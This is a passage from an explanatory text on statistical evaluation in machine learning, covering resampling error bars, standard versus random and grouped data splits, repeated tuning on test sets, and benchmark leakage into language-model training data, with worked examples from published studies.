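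Bootstrapping the runs also treats them as independent. If the runs use different splits of one dataset, the lower end of the interval is too high for a claim about new data, for the same reason that dividing by √J makes an error bar too small. Bouthillier and colleagues limit the conclusion to "the conditions defined by the experiments".

### BERT and XLM-RoBERTa

A method can have the better average but lose on most splits. Eve and colleagues found such a case when they fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews. They repeated the experiment on 50 datasets with 20 splits each, training 1,000 models per method, and measured each model's accuracy almost exactly on 600,000 other reviews. BERT was better by 0.56 points on average (p = 0.04). XLM-RoBERTa was slightly better on most splits, but its models occasionally failed badly, which lowered its average.

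A single split therefore tends to get the order of the averages wrong. It put BERT first in only 24% of the 50 datasets, and in 18% or less when the test set was larger, because a larger test set showed more reliably that XLM-RoBERTa had won that split. Averaging over five splits put BERT first in 30% of the datasets, and averaging over 20 put it first in 56%, because 20 splits are more likely to include some of the failures.

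The improvement from 24% to 56% is unlikely to be due to chance. Only the 20-split average gave the right order on 21 datasets, and only the single split did on 5 (exact McNemar test, p = 0.0025). But 56% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, with a 95% interval of 42% to 69%. Averaging over 20 splits removed most of the tendency to favour XLM-RoBERTa, but it did not reliably identify which average was better.

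The rule that counts wins would probably favour XLM-RoBERTa here, and a comparison of averages with enough data would favour BERT. Both results can be right, because the first method measures how often a model wins and the second measures its average score. Someone who will train one model and use it however it turns out should care about the average, which includes failed runs. Someone who can spot a failed run from its validation score and train again should include that check in the method and repeat the comparison. XLM-RoBERTa might then win on both measures.

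### Finding the order and certifying it

A significance test on repeated splits may find no difference between two methods even when the splits rank them correctly. Eve and colleagues examined this with three image networks on PatchCamelyon. For each of 50 datasets, they recorded whether the average over 20 splits ranked the two methods correctly and whether the corrected resampled t-test was significant in the correct direction. The table shows five of their 15 comparisons.

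| Better and worse network | Training images | True difference | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 | 240 | 0.9 points | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 240 | 2.5 | 62% | 96% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2, WideResNet101 | 400 | 3.9 | 78% | 100% | 10% |
| MobileNetV2, WideResNet101 | 640 | 4.0 | 74% | 100% | 26% |
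| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 640 | 4.0 | 76% | 100% | 32% |

Judged by the large benchmarking set, the difference was real in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The test on 20 splits never detected it in nine of those 14.

Adding splits can't make a small difference significant, because the corrected variance has a lower limit. With a fifth of the data used for testing, the average difference must be at least 1.15 times S to be significant with 20 splits, and 0.98 times S with unlimited splits. S is often several points when the test parts are small, so a researcher needs more data to show that a modest improvement is significant.

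The corrected test is probably also too cautious for these networks. If the average over 20 splits puts the networks in the right order in all 50 datasets, it can't be very noisy. Neural networks gained more from extra splits of this dataset than Nadeau and Bengio's approximation implies, and the same may be true of differences between networks. Eve and colleagues checked the test by comparing each network with itself, and it found a false difference in at most 8% of runs with two splits and at most 6% with three to ten. But this check is easy to pass, because both sets of scores come from the same dataset and its chance effects cancel out.

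Claiming that a method is better requires more evidence than choosing to use it. A hospital that has to use one of two otherwise equally suitable networks should normally pick the one with the better average over repeated splits, even if the difference is not significant. A paper that claims an improvement should report the difference with its corrected interval, and say so if the interval includes zero.

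### Many comparisons

If a researcher compares a baseline with 20 methods that are no better than it, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each test would need a p-value below 0.0025. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest that a similar correction could raise the threshold of their rule, but warn that such corrections become very strict as the number of methods grows. They also recommend highlighting every method that is statistically indistinguishable from the best one, instead of only the one with the top score.

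Comparisons across several datasets need other tests. A common choice is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size. But Bouthillier and colleagues note that papers often use only three to five datasets, which gives the test very little power. With five datasets, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so it can't reach the 5% level even if one method wins on all five. An alternative for so few datasets is to test each one separately, correct for the number of tests, and accept a method only if it improves on all of them.

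## What both kinds of error bar leave out

The test-set bootstrap and random resplits both treat the labelled examples as independent draws from the population on which people will use the model. This assumption often fails. For example, future cases may come from another source, or many of the labelled examples may be near-copies of one another. The score can then be wrong by much more than its error bar, and adding resamples or splits doesn't correct the error.

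In the running example, the official score is 85% and the average over 25 resplits is 83%. Suppose the classifier then gets 74% right on examples from another source. Both intervals may still be correct for the population the 1,000 examples came from, but neither applies to the other source.

### Standard splits against random splits

Language researchers have argued about this in print, beginning with part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on. For years, researchers compared English taggers on one standard split of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank collection. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018 that had each reported state-of-the-art accuracy, but could get only six to compile and run.

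On the standard split, the six taggers ranked in the published order, with accuracies from 96.5% to 97.7%, and every difference was significant by McNemar's test. Gorman and Bedrick then retrained the taggers on 20 random splits, with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They did the same with OntoNotes, in which a single annotator had relabelled much of the same text. The table shows how often the second tagger of each pair was significantly better, after a Bonferroni correction.

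| Pair of taggers | Lead of the second on the standard split | Significant, Penn Treebank | Significant, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 points | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

On the standard split, the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS was about 170 of the 130,000 test words. The lead nearly disappeared on random splits, and on OntoNotes the Stanford tagger was less accurate than LAPOS in 14 of the 20 random splits. Gorman and Bedrick suggest that the Stanford tagger was overfitted to the standard split, since papers that don't report an improvement on that split rarely get published. They recommend also testing any system claimed to be the new best on random splits.

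The evidence is narrower than the title suggests, because the other four pairs kept their order in nearly all the Penn Treebank splits. The Stanford result may simply reflect luck with the articles in the standard test set. Words from one article are not independent, so the p-values from McNemar's test are probably too small. Because the 20 splits share sentences, a reversal in 14 of them is also much weaker evidence than reversals on 14 separate texts would be.

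Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick think this is because they shuffled individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set. Shuffling sentences spreads such an article over the training and test sets, so the tagger has usually seen the test set's rare words during training.

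### Random splits against new text

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits also make systems look too good. They tested seven language tasks and compared random splits with three other kinds of test data, as well as the standard split where one existed:

- The longest sentences, about 10% of the data, with only shorter ones for training.
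- An adversarial split, whose test part is a cluster of similar examples chosen to differ as much as possible from the rest.
- A new sample of the kind of text that users would expect the system to handle, such as another news agency's articles, the next day's tweets or the following year's headlines.

Most of the scores in the table are error reductions, (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the system's performance and b is a simple baseline's performance. A perfect system scores 1, and one that matches the baseline scores 0.

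| Task | Standard | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Word classification from BERT's output | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Detecting swapped words from BERT's output | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Writing headlines | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Predicting emojis | none | 0.13 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
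| Classifying news | none | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Rating translations (error, lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Random splits were too optimistic on all seven tasks. Even the deliberately hard splits were too optimistic on some tasks: five for the longest-sentence split and four for the adversarial split. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should have several independent test sets. Where that isn't feasible, they recommend using several biased splits rather than several random ones.

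Rankings can also change between random splits and a new sample. Removing the tagger's final layer, which chooses the labels of a sentence jointly, lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930. This is one example with a small difference, so the paper supports its claim about scores much better than any general claim about rankings.

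The size of the gaps depends on what the researchers chose to count as a new sample. For tagging, they checked that their choice was reasonable by using a simple classifier to tell the new articles from the Penn Treebank's development set. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 64% for telling the Treebank's own test set from the development set. They also acknowledged that different annotators could explain the result for tagging, though not for the other tasks. Time alone can matter a lot. A headline-writing model trained on articles from 1994–1998 instead of 1999–2003 lost about half of its advantage over copying the first sentence when tested on articles from 2004, partly because newspapers had moved from "U.S." to "US".

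The two papers mostly address different questions. Random splits are a reasonable way to check whether a small lead depends on one particular division of the *Wall Street Journal* articles. They can't show how well a tagger will do on another newspaper, because every split contains only *Journal* articles. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later combined cross-validation results from several datasets to estimate how likely one model is to beat another. This is closer to using several test sets, though their two datasets for taggers were still closely related.

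Hard splits are best treated as stress tests. The difficulty of an artificially hard test set may not match that of future data, and for emojis the adversarial split was much too pessimistic. *BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) automates the idea with a tool that always puts the same extreme examples into the test set. The paper compares the tool's splits with random ones on ten public datasets, mainly by measuring how much the test part differs from the training part. This comparison doesn't show whether scores on the tool's splits predict performance on new data.

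### Falling scores and stable rankings

In the best-known experiment with new test sets, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures for building two image-classification test sets as closely as they could, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model scored 98.4% on the original test set, with a 95% interval from 98.1% to 98.6%, but 95.5% on the new images.

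The order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was roughly

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

in percent. The slope is above 1, so better models lost less. If years of tuning on the original test images had inflated the scores, the latest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images.

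A new test set can have errors of its own. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the ImageNet replication, which had matched new images to old ones using human judgements of how well each image fitted its label. Noise in those judgements biased the comparison. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

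Newer benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares 25 leaderboard entries on public and held-out tasks. Public and held-out scores differ by 2.7 points on average, and about 20 of the 300 pairs of entries change order (Kendall's τ = 0.87). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise concludes that ImageNet results support claims about how models rank on other image tasks better than claims about their error rates.

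A stable ranking is enough for choosing a model but not for deciding whether that model is good enough to use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues that an evaluation can rank AI agents consistently without showing whether any of them exceeds a fixed threshold.

Rankings are also easier to preserve when the models differ a lot in accuracy. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% on the original images, so even large changes in difficulty would leave most of them in order. The order did change among models with similar accuracy, and the model that ranked first on the original images came third on the new ones.

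### Related examples on both sides of a split

Suppose the 1,000 examples used so far are five scans from each of 200 patients. After a random split into 800 training and 200 test scans, there is a 99.8% chance that a given test scan has at least one scan of the same patient in the training set, so a model can score well by recognising patients. Resampling whole patients makes the error bar wider, but a score that is too high can only be corrected by keeping all of each patient's scans on the same side of the split.

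Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, measured this effect in a public archive of solar cells made with perovskites, a class of light-absorbing crystals. The models predict a cell's efficiency from a description of its materials and manufacture. Laboratories often report several cells made from the same recipe, so 62% of the 23,620 cells have exactly the same description as at least one other. After a random split, the training set contained a cell with the same description for 57% of the test cells, and a cell from the same publication for 96%.

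Han and Zhou tested how much duplicates help by scoring a lookup table that learns nothing about solar cells. It predicts the median efficiency of a test cell's duplicates, or the median of all training cells if there are none. In the setup used for the best published model, the lookup table had an average error of 2.934 percentage points of efficiency, compared with 2.936 for the published model.

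They then tested 13 models on random splits and on splits that kept related cells together. The table gives the average errors of the lookup table and two of the models, again in percentage points of efficiency.

| What the split keeps on one side | Lookup table | LightGBM (decision trees) | SciBERT+attention (neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 2.64 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Duplicates | 3.79 | 2.41 | 2.45 |
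| Publications | 3.70 | 2.85 | 2.87 |
| Institutions | 3.71 | 2.96 | 2.91 |
| Publications, divided by date | 4.56 | 3.48 | 3.23 |

LightGBM's error is 1.5 times as large on new institutions as on a random split. When Han and Zhou redrew the grouped splits, the standard deviation of a model's error among splits of the same kind was typically only 0.05 to 0.08 points. The difference between random and institution splits is more than ten times that standard deviation, and no amount of random resplitting would reveal it.

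Some of that difference could come from harder test cells. Han and Zhou therefore fixed the test cells and the size of the training set, excluded duplicates, and changed only whether the training set could include other cells from the same publications. Including them reduced the error by 0.22 points. In a similar experiment, including cells from the same institutions reduced it by 0.11 points.

Seven tree-based models ranked differently when the data were split by publication or institution instead of at random. Two random splits usually gave similar rankings, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. The median correlation between a random split and a split by publication was −0.21, and for a split by institution it was −0.25. Unlike the ImageNet models, these models had similar errors, so their order could change more easily. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the change, because the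 gap between a model and a common baseline varied by only about 0.02 points from one partition to the next.

Han and Zhou also argue that neural networks predict results from new institutions better than trees do. Their numbers don't establish this, since the best network led the best tree model by 0.022 points with an uncertainty of 0.057. The networks were clearly better on later publications, but much of that advantage arose because later cells were more efficient. Tree models can only average efficiencies from the training years, so their predictions were too low. Subtracting each model's average bias made the two families about equally accurate.

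The right grouping depends on the claim. A laboratory that wants to predict the efficiency of another cell made to a recipe in the archive can reasonably use a random split, but one with no cells in the archive needs results from a split by institution. Choosing the wrong split is common. Han and Zhou cite a survey that found leakage between training and test data in 294 papers across 17 fields.

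### An unlucky test set and an unstated step

Even when a split separates the independent units, the official test set can be unrepresentative by chance. Moutselos and Maglogiannis examined this separately from test-set sampling in their study of flaws in microscope slides. They first bootstrapped the 24 official test slides to evaluate an extra term in the training objective. The term raised F1 by 0.016 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.034), and by 0.019 when they retrained the model with another seed. The two seeds' scores differed by only 0.0035, so the improvement is probably real for slides like these.

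They then drew 200 random partitions of the 42 usable slides, in the same proportions as the official partition, and compared how the flawed areas were distributed. The official test set was equivalent to 3.9 slides with equal annotated areas, while the median partition was equivalent to 5.4. Only about 7% of partitions were worse than the official one. The earlier figure of about six slides counts only the pixels that the evaluation scored. A bootstrap of the official test set gives a wide interval but can't show that another division of the same slides would probably have given a narrower one.

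This survey took minutes because it needed no training. The mix of flaws in the training part was stable across partitions, so the researchers decided against retraining. That was a sensible way to save computing, but it means they didn't measure how much F1 would change on other partitions.

The largest error they found came from a step the original paper hadn't described, in which the evaluation program identifies the parts of a slide that contain tissue. Their rule for this step excluded 41% of the out-of-focus area but only 3% of the air-bubble area, because blurred tissue looks like background. The detector found 89% of the out-of-focus area that remained, but only 53% of all the out-of-focus area. Every resample and split would use the same rule, so neither kind of error bar includes this difference.

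### Repeated use of one test set

Suppose researchers test 20 models on the same 200 examples and publish the best result. If every model has a true accuracy of 85% and their mistakes are independent, the best score will be about 90% on average, so selection biases the published score upward by about 5 points. It also slightly narrows the error bar, because the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a score of 90% and 2.5 points for a score of 85%. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller.

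In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the bias by training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. Each run used a fresh out-of-bootstrap split and 30 random hyperparameter settings. They compared the test score of the setting chosen on the validation set with that of the setting chosen on the test set. Tuning on the test set raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language benchmark.

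In 35 of 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and Fregonara and colleagues describe it as small compared with natural variation. That is fair for a single run, but averaging over 30 runs cancels much of the random variation and none of the inflation. Resplitting therefore does not remove the inflation if the researcher tunes on the test part of every split.

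Tuning on the test set changes rankings more when only one model is tuned that way. Only two of the 40 models moved up in their benchmark's ranking when all were tuned on the test set, but 18 could overtake a better model when their rivals weren't. These results cover only random searches of 30 settings. People who study their errors on the test set and redesign their method may overfit more.

That slower kind of overfitting can happen without bad faith. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when a field works on one benchmark for years, it selects techniques that suit that benchmark, much as if it had used the test set for validation. Resplitting helps somewhat. In the running example, a new test part of 200 contains on average 40 of the old test examples, so any advantage specific to those examples shrinks to about a fifth. Resplitting doesn't remove a bias towards the dataset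 as a whole, because all the splits come from the same 1,000 examples.

### Test examples in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the benchmark itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this in four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question. If it then reproduced another test example that wasn't in the prompt, in full and with its reference answer, they counted that example as leaked.

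The model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved every problem in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but it could also write out 96% of the problems with their reference solutions. Over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked examples lowered its average from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost only about 1.5 points. The adjusted score is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some leaked problems anyway. The score also misses leaks that the model didn't recite.

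In a controlled test reported in *CoEval* (2026), a small model that had memorised 200 public science questions scored 100% on them, while a much stronger model scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and the stronger one 81%. Memorisation clearly inflated the small model's first score. The models' order on the fresh questions is less certain, because a 7-point difference on 100 questions is only slightly larger than its unpaired standard error of about 6 points.

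Newly written questions can detect such inflation in models whose training data is secret. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced a new set of problems similar to GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to be more likely to generate the original problems, which suggests that leaked data partly caused the drops.

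In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task programming benchmark used earlier as an example of repeated agent runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. An audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed found serious flaws in 59% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark. A standard error of 1.6 points for an agent's average score does not account for either problem.

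Resplitting can't correct for benchmark examples that leaked into a language model's pretraining data. If the whole benchmark leaked, every random test set consists of examples the model has already trained on, even if the researcher fine-tunes the model again on each split. The only remedies are to remove the leaked examples and pretrain again, or to test on examples that can't have been in the pretraining data.

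### Reliability beyond the average

A method may sometimes fail completely even if its reported average and error bar are accurate. Training can fail on one split and succeed on another, and the standard error of the average doesn't show how often it fails. Reporting the worst run and the number of failures is more useful, although a small number of runs can easily miss a rare failure.

A model may also do badly on one group of cases. Suppose that 20 of the 200 test examples come from a particular group and the classifier gets 12 of them right. Its accuracy is 60% in that group and 88% on the rest, which still gives 85% overall. The Wilson interval for the group runs from 39% to 78%, so the classifier is probably less accurate on this group, but 20 examples are too few to measure the difference well. A benchmark meant to measure it must include more examples from the group.

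Averages can also hide opposite changes in different groups. Moutselos and Maglogiannis compared two versions of their detector whose overall F1 scores were not significantly different. One version found 8 percentage points more of the pen marks and 4 points more of the tissue folds, but 4 points less of the out-of-focus area. Since out-of-focus areas made up more than half of the scored total, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A laboratory whose slides have many pen marks would have good reason to prefer the version that finds more of them.

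Finally, "reliable" may mean that a method works on other datasets. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) describes earlier research on the "benchmark lottery", in which modest changes to the set of tasks produce different winners. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) warns that researchers can't yet reliably predict how computer-vision methods will rank on new kinds of data.

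For a claim about datasets in general, the sample size is the number of datasets. Suppose a method beats its rival by 2 and 3 points on two datasets and loses by 1 point on a third. The average gain is 1.3 points, but with three results the 95% interval runs from −3.8 to 6.5, even if the researcher has measured each difference perfectly. That calculation also treats the three datasets as a random sample of the datasets people might use the method on, and researchers rarely choose their datasets that way.
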